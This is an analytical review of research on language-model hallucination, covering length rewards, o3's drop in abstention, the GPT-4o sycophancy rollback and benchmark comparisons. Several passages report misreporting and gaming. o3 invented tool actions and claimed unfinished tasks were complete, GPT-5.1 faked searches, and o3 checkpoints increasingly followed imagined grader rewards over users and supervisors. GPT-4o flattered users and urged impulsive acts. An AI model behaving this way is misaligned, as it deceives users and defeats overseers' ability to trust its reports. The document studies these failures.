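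None of this work measured factual accuracy, and the length bias may vary between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that simple features such as length had weak individual effects in Anthropic's human preference data, though combinations of them mattered.

The next experiment shows that AI judges can apply the same pressure without human raters. Developers also choose answer lengths for commercial reasons, which often favour short answers. Dora (2025) notes in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that short answers are cheaper and faster to produce.

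### Training that changes the amount of detail

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers, then used DPO on pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model had judged itself. The DPO step made biographies 22% longer. The table shows its effect on the average answer for three sets of factual prompts. "False" means an automated checker found no support for the claim.

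| Prompts | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca Fact (general requests) | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA (knowledge questions) | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The number of false claims rose on all three sets, while the share of correct claims fell slightly on two and rose on the third. In the biographies, the additional claims would have added about 6.5 errors at an unchanged error rate per claim. The actual increase was 8.2, so length explains roughly four fifths of it. The absolute error rates are probably too high, because a similar checker agreed with people on only 70% of claims when Zhao and colleagues tested it.

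Lin and colleagues also changed what the training rewarded. DPO on factual accuracy alone cut false claims to 23.9 per biography, but an AI judge preferred the ordinary DPO model's answers to general requests about 59% of the time. Their full method kept the model's own answers as examples for factual prompts and rewarded both helpfulness and accuracy. It produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 false claims per biography, with more correct claims and fewer false ones than ordinary DPO. So detailed answers don't have to contain as many errors as they did after ordinary training.

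Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, varied the pressure for detail directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on a reward of

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

where F is the number of correct claims and T the number of all claims. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The results are averages over six sets of prompts.

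| Reward | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% |
| Accuracy and relevance (λ = 0) | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% |
| With a weak reward for detail (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% |
| With a strong reward for detail (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% |

Models trained with the strong reward for detail made 57% more false claims than those trained with no such reward, while accuracy per claim barely changed. This is the clearest evidence that pressure for detail can by itself raise the number of falsehoods. All the trained models still made fewer false claims than the starting model, because training also rewarded accuracy.

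Under the formula, a reward for detail encourages riskier claims. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 29 of them correct. Without the detail term, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more than 71% likely to be right. With the detail term weighted at λ = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 62%.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a simpler reward, in which each correct claim adds 1 point and every claim, correct or not, subtracts a fixed amount ε. A claim with probability p of being right adds p − ε on average, so including it raises the expected reward whenever p exceeds ε. If ε were zero, even a wild guess would be worth adding, as it is under a right/wrong reward for short answers.

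A reward can also make answers shorter. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* rewarded an answer only if the checker found no errors in it, so each doubtful claim put the whole reward at risk. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped had been false or unsupported.

These gains may be fragile. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for training factual models, including those of Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. They could not fully reproduce any of them. They reproduced the accuracy gain from *FLAME*, but not its claim to preserve helpfulness. Their reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training, so its failure to show much improvement is weak evidence against the method.

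Amatya and colleagues also found that a model trained with one method on short questions with known answers gave long, imprecise answers to open-ended prompts. A model can evidently become wordier even if its reward contains no term for length.

### When brevity makes things worse

Asking for short answers can also increase hallucination. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) of the testing company Giskard tested 17 models for the *Phare* benchmark, using questions based partly on satire and misleading posts. One question was which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won an election. A model answered Italy and made up a confidential agreement to support this.

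The researchers gave the models either neutral instructions or a request to be brief. Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Dora, also of Giskard, suggests that a model needs room to explain why a question is mistaken. This is plausible, though some corrections are short, such as "that story is satire". A request for a few words may also imply that a short factual answer exists, which would encourage the model to supply one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

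The *Phare* result doesn't contradict the training studies either. Each additional sentence in a biography may contain an error, but an additional sentence in an answer to a question with a false premise may correct that premise. If hallucination rose after a developer shortened a model's answers, we would expect the increase mainly on questions with false premises. However, *Phare* changed only the instructions, and training a model to be brief could also teach it to correct mistakes briefly.

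### When length is a form of rater exploitation

Raters' preference for longer answers can be a separate cause of hallucination from rater exploitation, or it can be how that exploitation works. A developer could tell which by marking every error in the longer answer and asking the rater to choose again. If the rater still prefers the longer answer because its useful details outweigh the errors, the rater wasn't fooled, and the developer's problem is how to weigh detail against accuracy. If the rater switches to the shorter answer, the model was being rewarded for errors the rater had missed.

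The second case seems common enough to worry about, since raters often miss even errors that researchers have planted. Longer answers also make checking harder. Suppose a rater has time to check five claims and each claim has a 5% chance of being false. A ten-claim answer leaves five claims unchecked, which contain 0.25 errors on average. A twenty-claim answer leaves fifteen unchecked, which contain 0.75. Doubling the length triples the expected number of unchecked errors, even if the rater is just as careful and the error rate is the same.

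### Testing whether length explains a regression

Comparing errors per claim at equal length works best if the answers contain the same number of claims. Several easier methods don't work as well:

- Matching the number of words can mislead, because wordiness and content differ. On general requests in *FLAME*, DPO made answers 64% longer but added only 26% more claims.
- Giving both models the same instruction to be brief may not equalize their answers. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), one such instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%.
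- Cutting off the longer answer after ten claims favours it if the model starts with what it knows best. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues tested, 97% of claims in the first sentence were correct, against 91% in the rest.

The claims must also be relevant. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model that knew little about an immigration lawyer filled its answer with true statements about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 points for models that gave long answers.

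Chen and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones allows a rough version of the test. Dividing the average number of correct claims by the share correct gives about 60 claims per biography for both DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Yet only 31.8% of R1's claims were correct, compared with 39.8% of V3's, so length can't explain the difference. The result is less clear for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B was less accurate (15.5% against 26.5%), but it also made more claims per biography (about 69 against 38), so some of the decline could come from running out of facts.

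Short-answer tests such as SimpleQA largely remove the effect of length, because the grader marks one answer to each question. If a newer model gives more wrong answers on these tests, the main cause must be something else, such as abstaining less often or knowing less. OpenAI has said that o3 makes more claims overall, but on short questions an additional claim is usually an answer in place of "I don't know". Pressure for length might still contribute a little, since "I don't know" is about the shortest answer a model can give.

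## Two developer case reports: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and an update to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published error rates for the reasoning models but did not say how it had rewarded their answers in training. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days and named a reward signal that had probably done harm, but published no error rates for the update.

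### Did o3 lose knowledge or caution?

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives each model's shares of right and wrong answers on PersonQA and SimpleQA. Subtracting both shares from 100% should give the model's abstention rate.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
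| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: neither | 9% | 0% | 1% |

Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 abstained 29 fewer times than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 had answered, it got about 41% of the additional ones right.

This looks like a loss of caution rather than knowledge, since o3 got more questions right. Lucky guesses could hide a small loss of knowledge, but facts about people are hard to guess, so luck probably doesn't explain most of a 12-point gain. Either o1 declined to answer questions it could have answered correctly, or o3 had learned more facts, or both. Requiring both models to answer every question would help distinguish these explanations.

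The card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, which leaves some doubt about the subtraction. But o1's two rates add up to 63%, so they can't both be shares of attempted questions. If only the hallucination rate is a share of attempted questions, o1 abstained on 44% of all questions and o3 on 12%, which is still a steep fall.

OpenAI calls the effect minor on SimpleQA, which is true of the change in error rates. But o1 abstained on only 9% of those questions, which limited how much the error rate could rise through fewer abstentions. o3 abstained on almost none, and only about two of the nine additional answers per 100 questions were right. The size of a regression like this depends partly on how often the previous model abstained.

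o3 is more accurate than o1 on both tests. If a right answer earns 1 point, o1 scores higher than o3 on PersonQA only when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points.

The rates also apply only to models answering without web search. In its later card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports that o3 with browsing got 96.6% of PersonQA questions right and 2.4% wrong. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, so the regression probably mattered most to software developers, who often use the models without browsing.

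### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says in the card that o3 makes more claims overall, which describes the table but doesn't explain it. OpenAI adds that the cause needs more research.

OpenAI explains o4-mini's poor result by saying that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. In January 2025, however, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini, an earlier small model, got 21.7% of PersonQA questions right and 14.8% wrong, which leaves 63.5% neither right nor wrong. o4-mini got more questions right than o3-mini, but also more than three times as many wrong. Its size may explain why it knew less than o3, but judging by o3-mini, a small model can abstain from answering.

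Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model that can't read Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that can read a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

Abstention therefore fell sharply in both the larger and smaller lines of models, and within three months in the smaller line. This suggests that o3 and o4-mini shared some change. Reasoning itself can't have been the cause, because o1 and o3-mini were reasoning models too. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, it found that o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggested that the o1 models might be using their reasoning to recognize what they didn't know.

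### Was reinforcement learning responsible?

According to TechSpot, Neil Chowdhury of the nonprofit lab Transluce, a former OpenAI employee, hypothesized that the reinforcement learning used for the o-series may amplify problems that earlier post-training had reduced but not always eliminated.

Amplification is plausible, because small models trained with automated graders that gave no credit for "I don't know" nearly stopped giving that answer. But OpenAI also trained the more cautious o1 and o3-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning, so amplification can explain the difference only if something about the training changed for the newer models. OpenAI might have used more reinforcement learning, different tasks or a different reward for abstaining, but its public descriptions don't show whether it did. The cards for o3-mini and o3 use almost the same words to describe how the models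 learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, although o3-mini abstained on most PersonQA questions and o3 on very few.

*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, an independent analysis of OpenAI's figures, also attributes the rise to fewer non-answers, but argues that reasoning is probably not the cause. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also came to decline fewer questions and hallucinate more, while GPT-4.5 declined fewer and hallucinated less. The analysis infers from this that the cause lies earlier in the training pipeline, in something OpenAI did not do to GPT-4.5.

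The comparison shows that a model can become less cautious without reasoning training, but not that GPT-4o and o3 became less cautious for the same reason. GPT-4.5 may have declined fewer questions only because it could answer more of them correctly.

Nathan Lambert, a lead author of Tülu 3, suggested more specifically in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* that o3's odd hallucinations might mean OpenAI had used AI judges heavily, alongside programs that check mathematics and code. Using AI judges would let a developer train on many more kinds of task, but it would also reward some answers that only look right.

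If OpenAI introduced the AI judges between o1 and o3, that would explain why the change came with o3. But PersonQA results can't confirm this, because AI judges and reference-matching programs can both encourage guessing. Confirming it would require evidence that o3's wrong answers had become more convincing as well as more common, and the published figures don't show that.

OpenAI also trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools such as web search, which may have contributed to their hallucinations. A model that can look up a fact whenever it is unsure gets little practice at saying "I don't know", so it may answer anyway when it has no search tool, as in OpenAI's test. This would fit both models' results, and the contrast with o3's results when browsing, but it is a guess. One could check this by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with search and one without, and then testing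 both without search.

### What o3's training checkpoints add

The best later evidence about o3's training comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The paper examines whether reinforcement learning had made o3 do whatever it believed its grader would reward. It uses intermediate checkpoints from a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

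For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned two copies on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure was

how often the first copy used the style − how often the second copy used it

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference over the other authority's. Both copies read about both styles, so seeing a style mentioned can't easily produce the gap.

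The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership. The researchers then told the copies that graders reward either completing a task at all costs or honestly admitting failure. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had been told graders reward, much more than the early checkpoint's did.

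These results make Chowdhury's suggestion more plausible. If o3's graders gave no credit for "I don't know", a model that had become more responsive to graders would have been more likely to stop saying it. But Højmark and colleagues did not test ordinary factual questions, and the released o3 also went through safety training. The documents in the experiment described imaginary graders, so it does not identify the real ones. O3's rewards could have come from programs, AI judges, models of human preferences or a mixture.

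### Invented actions are a different failure

o3 also made false claims about what it had done. Transluce reported that o3 invented actions it had supposedly taken while working on a task, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 later confirmed the problem. According to that card, o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't, and sometimes fabricated prior experiences.

A model could invent fewer actions like these without doing better on PersonQA, and vice versa, although people often discuss the two problems together. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a politician may have no way to recall the right one, and the honest alternative is "I don't know". When a model falsely says it ran a program, the conversation available to it often shows that it didn't, and the honest alternative is "I didn't run it". The developer can also check the claim against a log.

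Lambert's second conjecture in Interconnects is that these invented actions came from training. OpenAI may have rewarded successful tool calls, and its checks may sometimes have counted a fake call as real. After a few such mistakes, the model would have learned to produce more fake calls. Lambert adds that this should be fixable, because the system that runs the tools can always confirm whether an action happened.

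Something similar happened in a later OpenAI model. According to OpenAI research quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour at deployment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for this behaviour. The bug shows that a faulty tool reward can teach a model to misrepresent its actions, but it does not show that o3's training had such a fault. Even if it did, the fault would not directly explain o3's wrong answers about people when it had no browser.

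Halstead and Westover propose another weak point, a reward model that scores the final answer without access to the reasoning behind it. Such a grader can't distinguish an exhaustive search from a false claim to have done one. The detection rate d would be close to zero for claims a model makes about its own work, and any claim that made the answer look more thorough would tend to increase the reward.

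In their own experiment, they asked an o-series model to factorize a number, with a comment in the prompt implying that the number was prime. The model usually found no factors, concluded that the number was prime and falsely claimed to have searched exhaustively. Without the comment, it reached the same conclusion almost every time but made the false claim much less often. A bias towards thorough-sounding answers doesn't by itself explain why the comment made the false claim more common. Perhaps the comment made the model more certain that the number was prime, and so more likely to describe the search that would have proved it.

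Models may invent some things without having been rewarded for it. People who have read a long report often mention that it took them an afternoon, and a model trained on human writing may say the same after reading for a few seconds. The remark doesn't help the user, and a grader would have little reason to prefer it. Imitation seems a natural explanation for some of the fabricated experiences, but a less convincing one for false claims to have finished a task.

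OpenAI later wrote that a model may pick up some deception from its pretraining text, and that reinforcement learning can also teach it to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick "fallible graders", because successful attempts earn a high reward. This is the closest OpenAI has come to endorsing the outside explanations. OpenAI still doesn't say which graders o3 fooled, or whether they were people.

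OpenAI then changed the reward. It gave gpt-5-thinking, o3's successor, tasks it couldn't do, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded the model for admitting this. The table compares how often the two models gave deceptive responses.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
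| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These large improvements came in situations much like those in the new training, so they fit the idea that rewards had sustained the problem. But gpt-5-thinking also differs from o3 in other ways, and OpenAI published no version of it without this training. On AbstentionBench, where the situations are less like the training, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. If the training caused this improvement, learning to admit that an image is missing apparently carried over only partly to other unanswerable questions.

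### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the withdrawn model as overly flattering or agreeable. OpenAI had wanted to improve the model's default personality, but gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

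According to the second post, OpenAI makes such updates with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

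Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose that the primary signal scores an honest reply a points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply b points higher. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, flattery earns the higher total reward when

w > a/(a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 2, flattery overtakes honesty when the weight on feedback exceeds one third. If that weight starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone leaves honesty ahead, but both together put flattery ahead. OpenAI has not published these weights, and changes to memory or data need not act through them, but this would explain its observation that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

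The two posts are not entirely consistent. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second says the April update introduced an additional reward signal based on it. Earlier versions may have used the feedback in some other way, but OpenAI doesn't say.

### What the tests missed

Before launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' concerns.

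The user trial was a poor safeguard in this case because it relied on thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. If people press thumbs up for flattery, a more flattering model should do well in both training and the trial. The experts had a better chance of noticing the flattery because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour.

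Factual errors might have got through as well. OpenAI says that at the time it used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good.

Neither post reports that the updated model made more factual errors, and OpenAI published no hallucination rate for it. It may well have made more in some conversations, because a model that agrees with a user's mistaken belief states something false, and users might also give "I don't know" a thumbs down. But flattery can also consist entirely of praise and encouragement, without any factual error.

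OpenAI's results for GPT-5 suggest that flattery and hallucination can change by very different amounts. During training, OpenAI scored responses for flattery and used the scores as a reward signal to reduce it. On its test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of about 64%. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell only from 52% to 47%, although OpenAI had also tried to reduce hallucination.

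### Comparing the two cases

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that using user feedback as a reward can do harm, but much weaker evidence against paid raters. OpenAI doesn't say where its primary reward signal came from. It could have come from paid raters' comparisons, AI judges applying written rules, or a mixture. If it came from paid raters, they had been keeping the flattery down.

It is also less certain that user feedback was to blame than people often assume. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it shows that the update was at fault but not which part. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. A proper test would retrain the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, and again without the memory changes or the fresher data, but OpenAI has published no such test. A researcher with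 an open model could still add a similar signal and measure both flattery and factual errors.

Outsiders can measure o3's fault precisely, but they don't know what to change to fix it. The PersonQA figures fit any of four causes: a grading program that matches answers to a reference and gives no credit for "I don't know", an AI judge that accepts false answers too easily, paid raters who dislike unhelpful answers, or tool training that left o3 unused to working from memory. OpenAI put out the o3 and GPT-4o releases in the same month, but that isn't enough reason to assume their faults share a cause. OpenAI has not said that it trained o3 on thumbs-up data, and agreeing with the user doesn't help a model answer a neutral question about a stranger.

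OpenAI could narrow this down without revealing its full training method. Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from an o3 training run more than a year after the model's release. Running PersonQA on the same checkpoints would show whether abstention fell during reinforcement learning or was already low beforehand. If it fell during reinforcement learning, comparing the average rewards for wrong answers and for "I don't know" would show whether training had favored guessing.

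## Error rates of released models compared

OpenAI's o3 abstained much less than o1, and OpenAI never fully explained why. Some of other companies' new models also abstain less than the models they replaced, but others abstain far more often, which suggests that the cause is not common to the whole industry.

### Knowledge and caution from one model to the next

Because AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate leaves out correctly answered questions, finding the share of all questions that a model got wrong takes a small calculation:

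wrong answers = hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy)

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore got about 37% of all questions wrong and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on only about 6%.

The table applies this calculation to four pairs of models, all tested on the first version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis lists accuracies of 56% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate as 88%. The figures for GLM, a family of open-weight Chinese models, come from Artificial Analysis (2026). For DeepSeek V4 Flash, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 96% and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of −23,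 which imply an accuracy of about 37%. A July update raised the net score by 7 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the whole gain to a lower hallucination rate, so the table uses the same accuracy for both versions.

| Models | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 39% → 57% | 49% → 37% | 12% → 6% | 81% → 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 55% | 39% → 22% | 5% → 23% | 88% → 50% |
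| GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.2 | 24% → 25% | 22% → 21% | 54% → 54% | 29% → 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → July update | 37% → 37% | 60% → 53% | 3% → 10% | 96% → 85% |

GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gives far fewer wrong answers, because it answers many more questions correctly. It also ran at a higher reasoning setting, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

The Gemini models differ almost entirely in caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than its predecessor and only one fewer right answer, a much smaller loss than in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. Either it detects its wrong answers well, or it learned new facts that made up for the right answers it withheld.

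DeepSeek's V4 Pro also had a higher hallucination rate than the older V3.2, at 94%, but a better net score, at −10 compared with −21. These figures imply that V4 Pro got about 43% of all questions right and 53% wrong. V3.2 must have got less than 38% right and could have got up to 59% wrong, so V4 Pro may well have stated fewer falsehoods overall.

Differences in knowledge can't explain most of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 got about the same number of questions right, yet GPT-5.5 gave about 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Answer length is also an unlikely explanation, since each question calls for one short answer. The models seem to have learned different habits for questions they are unsure about. Rewards for abstention, a teacher model's habits, or raters' dislike of "I don't know" could each produce this difference.

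The results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning always makes a model guess more. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' broader set of tests, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1, yet it abstained just as often on AA-Omniscience. The updated DeepSeek model got much better at long software and office tasks while its hallucination rate fell. Developers probably train such skills at least partly with automated graders, though the results don't show what DeepSeek changed.

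Companies' relative positions have also changed quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Anthropic led because of its low hallucination rates (28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 48% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1), while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly through accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 17%, and the rate for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was still fairly low at 36%. But in a September copy of the benchmark page by Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (67%) and a net score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%.

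Lasting features of a company, such as the kind of raters it hires, don't explain these reversals well. It seems more likely that developers change how they treat abstention from one model to the next, perhaps deliberately.

### The current leaders

On version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, which implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong, or about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at most about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

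Google's latest figure of 11% comes from a different set of questions than the earlier 88% and 50%, so the three don't establish a steady fall. No simple correction would make them comparable, because when the questions changed, Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46 while most models' scores fell.

Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the ranking. Across 86 models, scores on the published and unpublished questions were almost perfectly correlated, and the average difference was only 0.2 points. However, Fable's figures may partly reflect another model's answers, because Artificial Analysis tested it with a "default fallback" that apparently passes some requests to that model.

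A model can also have a very low hallucination rate because it hardly ever answers, in which case users learn little from it. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate (1%). It must have abstained or given partly correct answers on nearly every question it didn't get fully right.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders need to know who or what graded a model's answers in training to explain why it became more or less cautious. The next table lists the disclosed training signals and the results for three pairs already discussed.

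| Models | Right | Abstained | Disclosed about the newer model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT → after RLVR | 29.3% → 29.1% (PopQA) | 43% → 51% of the cases where it should (AbstentionBench) | Preference pairs labelled by AI, then program-checked mathematics and instructions |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% (SimpleQA) | Not separated from wrong answers | SFT and large-scale reinforcement learning |
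| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | 24% → 22% (SimpleQA) | 1% → 52% (SimpleQA) | Information from users, human trainers and researchers, in unstated proportions |

The best-documented pair shows hardly any regression. Caution changed most in the OpenAI pair, where outsiders know much less about the graders. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but the limited information about those graders makes it hard to test explanations on the models where they matter most.

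How R1 compares with V3 also depends on the test. R1 did better on SimpleQA but worse on TruthfulQA and in biographies. Automated graders could have made R1 guess more, but its training differed from V3's in several other ways.

Even a complete list of graders would not fully explain the differences in error rates, because two developers using the same kinds of grader could still reward abstention differently.

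### Long answers with citations

On AA-Omniscience, a model can easily avoid errors by declining the whole question. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks where declining is less natural. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to support its factual claims with citations. An automated judge searches the web for evidence and can read the full text of sources.

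GLM-5.2 shows how a model can look good on AA-Omniscience and do poorly on a test like this. Its official hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a third of GPT-5.5's because it often abstains, not because its answers are more reliable. It attempted only 47% of the questions, and about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 39% for GPT-5.5.

Declining to answer helps much less when someone asks a model to explain the case law on a subject. The model can probably give some relevant information, so declining altogether would be unhelpful. Instead, it has to assess each claim and citation separately as it writes. A model with limited knowledge that has learned to decline short questions may never have learned to leave a doubtful claim out of a long answer.

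Search tools make a large difference on this test. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% with search. Search therefore lowered Opus's rate by about 30 percentage points, nearly four times the gap between the two models when both used it. Comparing an old model without search to a new one with it will mostly measure the effect of search.

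Fan and colleagues also write that hallucination gets worse over a conversation, because the context grows and early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues found no such effect when they planted a mistake at the start of a biography. They could both be right, because a model writing a biography can move on from a wrong birthplace to the person's career, but a user who asks a follow-up question about an invented court case encourages the model to invent more.

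This kind of test could also help detect rater exploitation. Suppose a new model makes fewer errors than its predecessor on short questions but more on claims about specialist sources, even though both models have the same search tools and give answers of similar length. Its errors would then have moved to claims that raters seldom check. An increase in guessing alone would be more likely to raise error rates on both tests.

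### Invented references

Naboulsi's tests of open models suggested that post-training can make invented references much more common. Over the long run, however, they have become less common in released models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) rechecked 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the citations in literature reviews that ChatGPT wrote with GPT-3.5 were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up citations, though some other models still do.

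An invented reference is a nearly ideal error for exploiting raters, because it looks scholarly and takes time to check. If models were steadily getting better at exploiting hurried raters, we would expect invented references to be among the last errors to disappear. Their decline is therefore evidence against such a trend.

The decline in invented references is weaker evidence about errors in general. A program can check whether a reference exists, so developers could have dealt with this fault specifically once it became notorious. But that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Queen and Zou found that models still invent names of software packages, though less than before, and a program can check those just as easily. Hallucinations in niche subjects have also declined but not disappeared.

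A real reference can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. This helps explain why error rates are high on HalluHard, where a source has to support what the model writes, even though fake references have nearly disappeared.

The total number of fabricated references can rise even when newer models fabricate them less often. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent references after researchers widely adopted language models. Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. If a model's fabrication rate fell by 90% while people used it twenty times as much, the total would still double. Many of the 2025 papers also predate the newest models that Queen and Zou tested.

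Queen and Zou found that AI judges' preference for longer answers has weakened, but their preference for their own answers has strengthened. The first change should reduce the pressure on models to write long answers wherever developers use these judges as graders. The second means that a model trained on a judge's verdicts could be rewarded for resembling the judge, including its errors, and the effect might look a lot like distillation.

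### Has flattery increased?

In Queen and Zou's study, six of eleven claims about sycophancy and deception had expired, meaning that the fitted effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. One of the six was the claim that models abandon correct answers when challenged. The only kind of flattery that clearly grew was praise that follows the user's preference, such as rating a text more highly because the user likes it.

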